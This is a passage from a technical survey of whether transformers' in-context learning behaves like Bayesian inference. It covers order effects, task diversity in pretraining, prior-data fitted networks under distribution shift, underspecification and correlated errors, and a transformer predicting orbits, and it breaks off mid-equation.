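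Chlon and colleagues compared Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models, with a Bayesian predictor on coin flips. After 256 flips, the 7-billion-parameter model's log loss was 0.020 bits per flip higher than the Bayesian's, and the 14-billion-parameter model's was 0.011 bits higher. (Before scoring, the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the possible symbols to sum to one and mixed in 1% of a uniform distribution.) Averaging the smaller model's predictions over different orders of the flips reduced its excess loss to about 0.002 bits per flip, so most of the excess came from order effects.

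By 256 flips, any sensible rule gives nearly the same prediction, so short prompts are more informative. With four symbols and only four observations, the order-averaged prediction of the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.12 bits from the Bayesian prediction and 0.88 bits from the observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared. This favours the Bayesian description over simple counting. Adding one to each count fits the model about as well, but that is Laplace's rule extended to four symbols, which is also Bayesian.

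The added loss is not always small. Some of Chlon and colleagues' prompts contained a question and several passages of evidence whose order shouldn't matter. Averaging over orders lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B, but only a tenth as much for Llama 3.1 8B. To find the source of order effects, they trained small transformers on coin flips with and without information about each flip's position. Predictions did not depend on order in the transformers that lacked this information. In the others, the worst order they sampled added up to 0.010 bits of loss per flip, compared with about 0.002 bits for the average over orders.

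Chlon and colleagues' reply addresses order effects well but only partly addresses Falck and colleagues' results. Chlon and colleagues score each prediction after a prompt of real observations. In Falck and colleagues' martingale tests, the model predicts from its own earlier samples, so a small error can change the data the next prediction depends on. A model can therefore have a low log loss on real sequences and still drift when it generates a long one.

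### Newer models with a stated prior

The models in these exchanges date from 2024 or earlier. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) tested six newer ones, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* They put the prior in the prompt and checked whether the models gave it the right weight, rather than running a martingale test.

Each prompt listed some numbers scattered with a standard deviation of 60 around an unknown mean, and asked for the next number. A prompt could also give a distribution for the mean, such as a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 10. Bayesian prediction weights information by the inverse of its variance, so this distribution counts as much as 60²/10² = 36 of the listed numbers. If the prompt lists four numbers that average 560, the Bayesian answer is (36 × 510 + 4 × 560)/40 = 515.

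When the models answered without reasoning, none got even a third of the benefit that a Bayesian would get from such a precise statement. With reasoning, four of the six came within 0.3 of the Bayesian's root-mean-square error of about 9.4. Nguyen and colleagues also added a warning that the statement had a 10% chance of being wrong. A Bayesian then has to judge from the numbers whether to trust the statement. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 did this about as well as the Bayesian.

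Reasoning did not help in the earlier pairing task. GPT-4o's accuracy was 21.4% when Dalal and colleagues measured it from next-token probabilities and 9.0% when they asked the model to think step by step. The two studies used different models, but also different tasks. Nguyen and colleagues' prompts state the hypotheses and how much weight each deserves, so a model that can reason only has to do the calculation. In the pairing task, the model has to come up with the right hypothesis itself, and the prior that matters is the one it acquired in training.

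Nguyen and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on regression tasks with descriptions of this kind. The networks were not told how reliable the descriptions were, but learned this from the training data. Networks trained on descriptions that were right 90% of the time gave the descriptions a weight of about 0.88 when the prompt contained no examples. They used the same weight when every description in the test was right, and so got only 60% of the available benefit. An exact Bayesian with a prior taken from the same training data would make nearly the same error, because a prompt without examples contains no evidence that the descriptions have become more reliable.

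## In-context learning on tasks outside the pretraining distribution

A transformer in use will be given prompts whose tasks never occurred in its training data. An exact Bayesian whose prior is the pretraining task distribution gives such a task zero weight, however many examples the prompt contains. Training rewards a transformer for predicting as that Bayesian would, and in experiments, transformers trained on only a few different tasks fail on new tasks in the same way. Those trained on many different tasks can depart from the Bayesian's predictions and do much better.

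### Regression tasks from a fixed list

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this with linear regression in eight dimensions. A task is a vector w of eight numbers, and each prompt contains up to 16 examples of one task. In each example, the input x is eight standard normal draws, and the output is w · x plus normal noise with variance 0.25. Before training, they drew M task vectors from a standard normal distribution. Every training sequence used one of these vectors, with fresh inputs and noise. To test on new tasks, they drew new vectors from the same distribution.

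They compared the transformer with two exact Bayesian predictors. The first has a uniform prior over the M listed vectors, so it is the best possible predictor for the training tasks. It estimates w as a weighted average of the list:

ŵ = Σ_i p_i w_i, with p_i ∝ exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i · x_j)² / 2σ²),

where j runs over the examples seen so far and σ² is the noise variance. The second has the whole normal distribution as its prior, which makes it the best possible predictor for new tasks. Its estimate is ridge regression:

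ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs seen so far and y is the vector of their outputs.

A one-dimensional example shows how the list predictor and ridge regression differ. Suppose the list contains only the slopes 1 and −1, and the new task has a slope of 0.5. After one example with x = 1 and y = 0.5, the list predictor's odds in favor of a slope of 1 are 55 to 1, and its estimate is 0.96. Ridge regression's estimate is 0.4. After four such examples, the list predictor puts almost all its probability on 1, the closest slope in its list, while ridge regression's estimate is 0.47.

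With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the list predictor. It was nearly optimal on those tasks and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, the transformer's errors became less like the list predictor's and more like ridge regression's.

More training on the same list of tasks should bring a network closer to the optimum for that list. Raventós and colleagues tested this by raising the number of training sequences from 128 million to 256 million and then 512 million. With up to 2^14 (16,384) tasks, the extra data moved the transformer away from ridge regression and towards the list predictor. With 2^15 (32,768) tasks or more, it moved the transformer closer to ridge regression, on both training tasks and new ones. They found the same threshold when they doubled the number of training steps instead of enlarging the batches.

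The list is still far from covering the space at this point. By a rough calculation, a typical new task is about 0.9 away from the nearest of the 32,768 vectors. Predicting with that vector would add about 0.8 to the squared error, three times the noise variance. The transformer did about as well as ridge regression on new tasks because it did not reach the optimum of its training objective. Its loss on the training tasks was higher than the list predictor's.

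Raventós and colleagues tested some simpler explanations. To check whether the transformer was undertrained, they trained a smaller one, with a threshold between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, for four times as long, and the threshold did not move. To check whether the transformer had stored the listed vectors imprecisely, they compared it with a Bayesian predictor that replaced each vector with a small normal distribution around it. The transformer still beat this predictor, even at the width that worked best on new tasks. Nor does the transformer seem to default to ridge regression regardless of the task distribution. When the task vectors came from a Laplace distribution, for which ridge regression is not optimal, a transformer trained on enough of them approached the best predictor for that distribution.

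The threshold rose slowly with the dimension of the problem, from roughly 2^14 tasks in 8 dimensions to 2^16 in 32, although the number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially. Weight decay lowered the threshold but somewhat reduced accuracy. Making the small transformer deeper or wider raised the threshold, which suggests that networks with more capacity memorize more easily.

### Whether the departure is Bayesian

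Raventós and colleagues call the behavior above the threshold non-Bayesian because it is not optimal for the pretraining task distribution. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reply that whether it is Bayesian depends on the assumed prior. Ridge regression is Bayesian under the normal distribution from which the task vectors were drawn. They propose that training resembles Bayesian inference over two predictors, one that memorizes the list of pretraining tasks and one that generalizes. The generalizing predictor has a higher prior weight because it is simpler.

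On their account, the transformer's prediction is an average, with weight p on the memorizing predictor and 1 − p on the generalizing one. The weight changes during training according to

log(p / (1 − p)) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

Here N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. ΔK is a penalty for the extra complexity of the memorizing predictor, which has to store the list. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs and raising the result to a power β. They fitted only α, β and γ to the transformer's behavior.

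They tested the formula on linear regression, on a classification task, and on a task in which the network is given the colours of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. The generalizing predictor for the urns is Laplace's rule extended to several colours. Across 72 combinations of settings, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the regression predictions on average. It agreed with 92% of the classifications, and its rank correlation with the urn predictions was 0.97.

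The formula also explains why some transformers generalize at first and memorize later. The complexity penalty dominates early in training, but the evidence for the memorizing predictor keeps growing. The two are level when

N = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

If α is 1/2, this time becomes 16 times as long when the penalty doubles and the difference in loss halves. With a long list, the two predictors become almost equally good on the training tasks, so this time can exceed the length of any realistic training run.

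This describes well which predictor a transformer ends up with, but it differs from Bayes' rule. An ordinary Bayesian's log odds grow in proportion to the number of training sequences, N, whereas here they grow as N^(1−α), so later sequences count for less. This discount has a large effect in the regression experiment with 32,768 tasks. The list predictor loses at most 15 bits per sequence relative to someone who knows the task, because each task has a prior weight of 2^−15. The predictor with the normal prior loses about 22 bits on average. Over 128 million sequences, the difference comes to about 900 million bits, while storing the list takes about 8 million bits at 32 bits per number. A Bayesian who weighted predictors by their description length would therefore have memorized the list, but the transformer generalized.

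The other difference is that p is the same for every prompt. A Bayesian who was unsure which prior was right would also update the weights on the priors using the prompt, shifting towards the generalizing predictor if the examples fitted no task on the list. If that predictor started with a weight of 1%, the Bayesian's total log loss over the prompt would exceed the predictor's by at most 6.6 bits, whereas with fixed weights the excess can be as high as 6.6 bits on every prediction. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula to prompts from the training tasks and leave its extension to new tasks, where this difference would matter most, for later work.

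The two groups also disagree about long training runs. In the urn experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues saw transformers drift slowly towards memorizing even when the list was long, while Raventós and colleagues found that longer training only brought such transformers closer to ridge regression. Both findings could be right if the drift in the regression experiments was too slow to detect.

On either reading, a transformer trained on a long list of tasks predicts much like a Bayesian with a normal prior, which gives positive density to every new task, rather than one whose prior is the pretraining task distribution. The problem in the prompt is then realizable for the transformer, although it is misspecified for an exact Bayesian whose prior is the list. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, enough further training could make it misspecified for the transformer too.

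### Networks trained on synthetic data

The same question matters in practice for prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), transformers that make predictions about tables of data. A hospital might put the records and outcomes of 500 past patients in the prompt, along with the record of a new patient whose outcome is unknown. The network predicts that outcome in one forward pass, without training on the hospital's data. TabPFN and TabICL, two leading families of PFNs, learn to do this from millions of synthetic tables. Their designers generate these tables from random causal graphs in which each variable is a random function of others. The prior is therefore explicit, but real tables may not resemble anything it produces.

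Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, split the tasks that a PFN meets in use into two groups. A share λ consists of tasks that the prior could have generated, though perhaps with different frequencies. The remaining 1 − λ has zero probability under the prior. It includes relations between columns that the synthetic process cannot produce, and also tables with more rows than any in training. They then compare the network's log loss with that of someone who knows the true task each time:

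excess loss = coverage + λ (context + amortization + transport) + (1 − λ) off-support.

| Term | Source of the loss | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The prompt has too few examples to identify the task, even for an exact Bayesian | No |
| Amortization | The network's predictions differ from the exact posterior predictive on tasks drawn from the prior | No |
| Coverage | The true task differs from the closest one the prior can generate | No |
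| Transport | Real tasks favour those on which the network does better or worse than average | Yes |
| Off-support | On tasks outside the prior, the network does better or worse than the closest task the prior can generate | Yes |

The prior error is the sum of the coverage, transport and off-support terms. In the regression experiment, λ is zero for new tasks, because a fresh draw from a normal distribution has zero probability of matching a vector on the list. With 32,768 tasks, a distance of 0.9 from the nearest one gives a coverage error of about 1.6 nats per prediction. Given enough examples, a transformer can still come close to the true task, which makes the off-support term negative and cancels most of the coverage error.

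Measuring the three parts of the prior error on real tables is still an open problem. Hülskamp and colleagues focused on amortization, the only term that pretraining controls. No one can compute the exact posterior predictive for the priors behind current PFNs, so they trained TabICL networks on a simpler prior, in which a small random neural network with four inputs assigns each row to one of two classes. For each test table, they approximated the exact posterior predictive with 24 long runs of Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of sampling methods that includes HMC.

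The PFNs came very close to this reference for prompts of 4 to 4,096 examples, though their log loss was slightly higher. The remaining error was concentrated on a few inputs near the class boundary. With 1,024 or more examples, a tenth of the inputs accounted for over 80% of the KL divergence from the reference. The error was also larger in long prompts, relative to the uncertainty in the reference itself. With 64 examples, the largest PFN was 1.7 times as far from the reference as a single Markov chain was, and with 4,096 examples it was 5.5 times as far. Its probabilities were well calibrated on average, so a calibration check alone would not have revealed the discrepancy.

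They then multiplied every input by 1.5, 2 or 3 and labelled the new inputs with random networks from the same prior. This covariate shift leaves the exact Bayesian answer correct, because in this prior the labelling network does not depend on the inputs. With 64 or more examples in the prompt, the gap between the PFN and the reference grew with the size of the shift. The prior is right here, but the network fails to carry out the inference on inputs that were rare in training. On corrupted photographs, by contrast, accurately computed posteriors had done worse than ordinary training because the prior was poor for those images.

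### Disagreement between separately trained networks

The exact posterior is intractable for the priors used in practice, but part of the amortization error can still be detected. Averaging the predictions of separately trained PFNs lowers the log loss unless the networks all agree, for the same reason that averaging over orders did for language models. The gain measures only the errors that differ between networks, not the ones they share.

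Hülskamp and colleagues found that the usual ways of scaling up do not remove the disagreement. The error from having a finite sample of synthetic tables fell roughly in proportion to the amount of pretraining data. Disagreement fell quickly up to about 10,000 tables, but beyond that the share of predictions on which two small TabICLv2 networks chose different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. In a separate comparison, increasing the number of parameters from 1.5 to 9 million reduced this share from 7.5% to 5.9%.

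Averaging the predictions of several networks recovers some of the loss. In one experiment, eight full-size TabICLv2 networks were each trained for about a quarter of the official number of steps. On 170 real classification datasets, averaging their predictions improved the log score by about 0.8% over a typical single network, and the gain was the same after each of the three training stages. On another benchmark, the averaged predictions beat a typical network's on all 51 datasets and roughly matched the official network's.

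The networks also disagreed more on data unlike the prior. The typical divergence between them was 0.0011 nats on 30 datasets within the prior's range and 0.0043 nats on 38 datasets that were too large, had too many columns or classes, or came from different times or groups. They chose different classes on about 1% of predictions in the first collection and 2% in the second, but that difference could be due to chance. The two collections differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of misspecification is responsible.

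### Reweighting the prior

How much can a small amortization error grow when the test tasks have different frequencies from the training tasks? Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove an upper limit for regression. If the true functions never exceed R in size, a transformer's expected squared error on the test tasks, not counting noise, is at most

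4R √((χ² + 1) A) + 2B.

A is how much the transformer's squared error exceeds the exact Bayesian predictor's on the pretraining tasks, and B is the exact Bayesian predictor's error on the test tasks. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the test distribution is from the pretraining distribution. To calculate it, one divides each task's test probability by its pretraining probability, squares the ratio, averages the squares over the pretraining distribution and subtracts one.

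Suppose that R is 1, A is one millionth, and the test tasks all come from a slice that made up 1% of pretraining. Inside the slice the ratio is 100, so χ² + 1 is also 100, and the first term is 0.04. If the slice made up only a millionth of pretraining, the first term would be 4, which guarantees nothing because the squared difference between two numbers between −1 and 1 is never above 4. If any share of the test tasks has zero probability in pretraining, χ² is infinite, so the theorem covers a prior that weights the test tasks poorly but not one that leaves some of them out.

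Ma and colleagues apply this to a prior that mixes functions of different smoothness. If the test functions have smoothness β and d inputs, the error after n examples is at most a constant times n^(−2β/(2β+d)), even though the transformer isn't given β. This holds for every test distribution within a fixed chi-squared divergence of the part of the prior with that smoothness. Allowing a larger divergence requires a larger transformer and more pretraining. They also prove that, if the ratio of test to pretraining probability is bounded, no predictor can have a faster rate, even one that is given the test distribution.

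These guarantees assume that training finds the weights with the lowest training loss, which gradient descent may not do. They also don't specify how large the transformer has to be. In a simulation with five inputs and 30 examples per prompt, a trained transformer was almost as accurate when some of the functions' coefficients came from [0, 1] instead of [−1, 1], a range still within the support of the prior.

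The designer of a prior can prepare for unusual tasks by giving them more weight. Suppose a single number θ describes each task, and a new task has θ = 6. A standard normal prior gives this value a density of about 6 × 10^−9, while the much heavier-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom gives it 0.002. A Bayesian with the normal prior therefore needs about 18 more bits of evidence from the prompt to identify the task than one with the t prior. For a typical task near zero, the Bayesian with the t prior needs more evidence, but only by about 0.1 bits.

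Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove bounds suggesting that heavy-tailed priors help a model identify tasks after a distribution shift but make it harder to learn from a limited number of training tasks. A few extreme tasks can dominate the training loss, so a small sample represents the full distribution poorly. Azizian and Hasan also cite three 2025 studies that found only limited extrapolation to tasks outside the training distribution.

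### Instructions and tasks with zero prior weight

Some prompts combine a familiar task with an unfamiliar instruction. In Indian English, "please revert" can mean "please reply", but a model trained on a lot of code may associate "revert" only with "undo". *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) analyzes an extreme version in which the training data never pair the instruction with the intended task. Bayes' rule then multiplies the weight of that task by zero, and the examples that follow cannot raise it again.

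A real transformer is a smooth function of embeddings, the numerical vectors that represent words, so it produces some finite output for any instruction. To model this, Tong and colleagues start from an instruction that occurs with the task and follow a path through embedding space to an unfamiliar one. They assume that the instruction's evidence, measured as a log-likelihood ratio between tasks, changes smoothly along the path and stays finite. Under this assumption, enough examples can outweigh the instruction. If the unfamiliar instruction counts against the right task by 20 nats and each example counts in its favour by 2, the evidence balances after 10 examples, and after 15 the odds on the right task are about 22,000 to one.

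The result depends on the number of separate misleading instructions. If one instruction applies to the whole prompt, its penalty is fixed, and the error of this extended Bayesian predictor falls exponentially with the number of examples. If every example comes with a different unfamiliar label, each label can add another penalty. If each label added a penalty of 3 nats and each example provided only 2 nats of evidence, the penalties would outweigh the evidence, and a longer prompt would widen the gap.

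The finite value that replaces the zero depends on the architecture and the details of training, because the pretraining distribution leaves it undetermined. Two networks that match the same Bayesian predictor everywhere in the training distribution could therefore respond differently to the same new instruction. Tong and colleagues call the extension "model-induced" and show how a transformer's scoring function can supply one. The bound for a real model also includes the difference between that model and the extended predictor, which must stay small for the examples to determine the model's prediction.

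They also consider tasks that have zero prior weight as a whole but break down into familiar steps. For example, a model might never have seen a request to find the dates in a contract, convert them to another calendar and list those that fall on a holiday, but it can do each step. The final error is then at most the sum of the errors of the steps. If each step fails 1% of the time, a 20-step plan could fail up to 20% of the time, and a single unreliable step can ruin the whole plan. The analysis takes the plan as given, but finding a good plan may itself be a task outside the prior.

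### Silent failures

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) examined failures of TabPFN and TabICL under distribution shift. Designers draw the labelled examples and the new cases in each synthetic training table from the same process. This sampling assumption can fail in use, for example when a hospital supplies records from one year and asks about patients from another. The PFN can then lose accuracy without warning.

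One remedy is to include distribution shift in the prior, as Drift-Resilient TabPFN does by training on synthetic data from causal models that change over time. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 14 datasets with various kinds of shift. Shift remained harmful on every dataset where it had been harmful before, and the new prior made results worse on three of the datasets. Including one kind of shift in a prior may not help with other kinds.

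Their own method, CALD, is meant to detect harmful shift without labels for the new cases. In effect, it tests whether a small set of labelled cases from the original distribution, called the anchor, constrains the network's predictions on the new cases. CALD briefly fine-tunes the last part of the network to contradict its own predictions on the new cases while remaining correct on the anchor. If the new cases resemble the anchor, these two aims conflict and the loss on the anchor stays high. If they don't, the network can change its predictions on them with little effect on the anchor, and the loss on the anchor ends up lower.

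To decide what counts as a low loss, the user first runs the procedure on K batches from the original distribution. CALD raises an alarm if the anchor loss for a new batch falls below the α-quantile of the losses from these runs, and the probability of a false alarm is then at most α + 1/(K + 1). With α = 5% and 99 batches, this bound is 6%. The guarantee requires the user to fix all the settings in advance, so it doesn't cover the main benchmark results, for which the researchers chose learning rates using data they knew to be shifted.

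On the 14 datasets, CALD detected harmful shifts at least as well as 15 other detectors. It also offered the best trade-off on harmless shifts, which often trigger detectors that respond to any change in the inputs. The theorem that explains why CALD works applies only to very severe shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where Nguyen and colleagues estimated it. On nine of those ten, they did find the predicted difference in how strongly the two aims conflict, so the support for CALD at moderate levels of shift is empirical.

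## What failures under distribution shift reveal about the hypothesis class

Networks that predict well on their training distribution often fail on a different one, and many of them make the same errors there. Misspecification can produce this pattern, because a learner whose hypothesis class lacks the truth errs in a consistent direction. But a network can also fail this way when some setting of its weights would do well on both distributions, so shared errors alone don't show that the class is misspecified.

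### Four possible faults

A network can do well on new examples from its training distribution, the source, but badly on examples from another distribution, the target, for several reasons. The class may be inadequate, so that no setting of the weights does well on both, just as no straight line can fit a curve. The choice of function may be underdetermined, because the class contains a good function but also bad ones that fit the source equally well, and which one training produces depends on accidents of training. There may be a shortcut bias, where the class also contains a good function but training reliably produces an easier rule that works only on the source. Finally, the relation of output to input may have changed, so that the same input calls for a different answer in the target. In that case, the sampling assumption is false and a larger class would not help.

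*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) gives an example in which the relation between input and label changes. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Suppose that half of all lesions are cancerous, and that doctors marked 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. Among unmarked lesions, 10% are then cancerous. If the network is used before any doctor has seen the patient, no lesion is marked, so 50% of the unmarked ones are cancerous. Using the ink was right in training, but the absence of a mark no longer makes cancer less likely.

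### Training on both distributions

One way to tell these faults apart is to train the same architecture on source and target data together and measure its accuracy on new examples from each. Accuracy on the training examples isn't enough, since these networks can fit random labels. If the network does well on new examples from both, the hypothesis class was adequate. The experimenter also trains several copies on the source data alone, from different random starting points, and compares their predictions on the target data.

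| Fault | Same architecture trained on both | Copies trained on the source alone |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate class | Does badly on at least one, but a richer architecture does well on both | Usually agree and are wrong |
| Underdetermined choice | Does well on both | Disagree on the target |
| Shortcut bias | Does well on both | Agree and are wrong |
| Changed relation | Does badly on at least one, and so does any richer architecture | Usually agree and are wrong |

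The richer architecture is necessary because an inadequate hypothesis class and a changed relation can otherwise look the same. For the curve y = x², a straight line fitted to [0, 1] and [1, 2] together has 16 times the squared error of separate lines fitted to each interval. A single quadratic fits both intervals perfectly, so the larger error comes from the restriction to straight lines rather than a change in the relation.

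A good result from joint training is more informative than a bad one, since a bad result may only mean that gradient descent failed to find a function that was in the class. But a good result can hide a change in the relation between images and labels, because a flexible network can learn a separate rule for each dataset if the images reveal which one they come from. Agreement between copies of a network is weaker evidence than disagreement, because copies that differ only in their random starting points sample a small part of the functions that fit the data.

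### Cats and dogs on shelves

In the version of MetaShift, a collection of animal photographs, that *HSFM* (2026) uses, the objects pictured with the animals are a spurious feature. The training set has 611 cats, all on sofas or beds, and 512 dogs, all on benches or bikes. The test set has 201 cats and 259 dogs, all pictured with shelves. Two rules fit all 1,123 training pictures. One identifies the animal, and the other labels pictures with indoor furniture "cat" and all others "dog".

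To illustrate the test with invented results, suppose ten copies of a network each answer "cat" for every shelf picture, because shelves look like indoor furniture. Each gets 201 of 460 right, or 44%, and no two disagree. This suggests a shortcut bias or an inadequate class. If instead five copies always answer "cat" and five always answer "dog", their average score is 50% and 25 of the 45 pairs disagree on every picture, so the choice was underdetermined.

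In either case, the experimenter next adds the 81 shelf pictures in MetaShift's validation set, 34 of cats and 47 of dogs, to the training set. If a network trained on all 1,204 pictures scores 90% on the test set and still does well on new pictures of sofas and bikes, its class was adequate all along. A model that receives only the average colour of each picture might separate bedrooms from streets, but its class is inadequate because, even with the shelf pictures added, it could hardly do better than the 56% it would get by always answering "dog".

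Suppose the relation between pictures and labels changes. The new pictures again show sofas and bikes, but someone has swapped the words "cat" and "dog" in the labels. A network trained on either collection alone would do well on that collection. If nothing else distinguished the collections, a network of any size trained on an equal mixture would be right only half the time on average.

### Fifty copies of an image network

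To run the comparison between copies at scale, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. They tested both groups on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Accuracy on ObjectNet (%) | Pairs disagree, ImageNet (%) | Pairs disagree, ObjectNet (%) |
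|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 25.9 | 16.0 | 50.9 |
| BiT | 86.2 | 52.0 | 6.4 | 25.3 |

Part of the rise in disagreement comes from the choice of objects. On ImageNet photographs of the 113 kinds of object that also appear in ObjectNet, pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed 24.5% of the time, still less than half the rate on ObjectNet. The copies' accuracy also varied more on corrupted images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict its accuracy on corrupted ones.

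D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies differed more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on the new one.

The disagreement between copies is good evidence that the training data left many predictions underdetermined, but the same figures also imply a lot of shared error. Two ResNet-50 copies agree on 49.1% of ObjectNet photographs, and on average they can both be right on at most 25.9%, so they must give the same wrong answer on at least 23.2%. For BiT, a larger network, the corresponding minimum is almost the same, 22.7%, even though its copies disagree half as often. The BiT copies started from the same pretrained weights, which probably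 made them agree more. Since no copy was trained on ObjectNet, these results can't show whether the shared errors come from a shortcut bias or an inadequate hypothesis class.

### Changing the bias

If changing only the learner's bias improves accuracy on the target distribution, the original class probably contained a better function than the one training found. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) compares ConvNeXt, a common image network, with a version whose architecture has built-in symmetry under quarter turns. The symmetric version was 15.26 points more accurate when both were trained on one collection of pet photographs and tested on dogs from another. It was also 2.25 points more accurate on tissue slides from new hospitals and 1.49 points more accurate on scenes from a different collection.

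An ordinary network with enough filters could compute anything the symmetric one computes, by storing each filter in four orientations. The symmetry therefore only removes functions from the set a large ordinary network can compute. The evidence is a little weaker when the two networks are the same size, because the symmetric one reuses its weights and so can have more filters.

A robotics experiment changed the training objective instead. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports that changes in the visual scene reduced the success rates of two such models, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, by 37.6 and 52.3 percentage points. A model trained with the paper's method, DILL, which teaches it to keep information about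 the task and suppress information about its surroundings, lost 12.5 points. Under all four kinds of visual change, DILL also did better than the base model trained on DILL's altered images with the ordinary objective of imitating demonstrations, so extra variety in the images does not explain its whole advantage.

### Five-legged dogs

The clearest recent cases of consistent error come from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added a leg to pictures of animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo and a row to a chessboard, then asked five leading models to count. All five answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered pictures they averaged 17% accuracy, and only 2% when counting legs. About 76% of their answers were the familiar number, and this share varied little between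 models from three companies.

In ordinary pictures, counting a dog's legs and recalling that dogs have four give the same answer, so training hardly distinguishes between the two methods. The models' agreement points to a shared bias or a shared limitation. To find out which, Vo and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier to the output of vision encoders, the parts of the models that process images. The classifier got the number of legs right 95% of the time, which suggests the information is available and the rest of the model doesn't use it. This evidence is only indirect for the five models above, because the test requires access to a model's internals, which companies don't usually provide for commercial models. Removing the background, which makes the subject less recognizable, raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%.

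The familiar answer may be the best one under the training distribution. Suppose one dog picture in a million shows five legs, and a model miscounts the legs 5% of the time. When its count is five, the odds are still about 50,000 to one that the dog has four. The benchmark makes five-legged dogs common, which changes the relation between the model's count and the right answer. So this failure could also be attributed to a changed relation, even though the pictures themselves determine the answer.

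Vo and colleagues mainly tested models from early 2025, though they report similar behaviour in GPT-5 and Grok-4. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) confirms the pattern on a separate set of edited images. GPT-5's counting accuracy was 93.2% on the originals and 15.1% on the edited versions, where 84.5% of its answers gave the usual count. But on edited industrial images it scored 85.1%, compared with 72.6% on the originals, so expectations don't always override the image.

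### Correlated errors that prove little

Separately developed language models also tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models and between models with the same developer or base architecture. This is consistent with a common bias, but the paper points out that accurate models may also agree because some wrong answers are closer to correct than others.

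Correlated forecasting errors are even harder to interpret, because perfect forecasters would have them too. If the true probability of an event is 0.3, two perfect forecasters both say 0.3, and if the event happens, both are off by 0.7. Over many questions their errors would have a correlation of exactly one, with no misspecification. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters, and concludes that the three are effectively "a single oracle with noise". Showing that they share a bias would require evidence that their forecasts err in a predictable direction, for example that events given a probability of 0.3 happen half the time.

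### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) changed the task rather than the inputs. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position, using ten million simulated solar systems, or about 20 billion tokens. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in planets' positions in new systems.

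They then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, they searched for the formula that best described the network's force predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple learner that was given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

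An orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, so Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces in the first experiment and supplied two forces from every test orbit in the second. The missing mass therefore doesn't explain the failure, but the failure doesn't show that the original problem was misspecified. The simulated planets do not affect each other, so each one follows an ellipse, as Kepler found decades before Newton's law of gravitation. A network that fits ellipses can predict these orbits perfectly without representing force.

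The same thing happened with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predicted legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned such networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. Different boards with the same legal moves are nearly interchangeable for predicting the next move, so telling them apart would have done little to reduce the training loss. Each network fitted its own task well but learned a poor prior for the next task.

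Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) tested whether transformers are capable of the Newtonian solution. They first found a problem with how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, its internal map of positions was distorted. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up.

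They then varied how many past positions the network could see. For short time steps Δt, Newton's law gives the next position from the last two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM · Δt² · r(t)/|r(t)|³,

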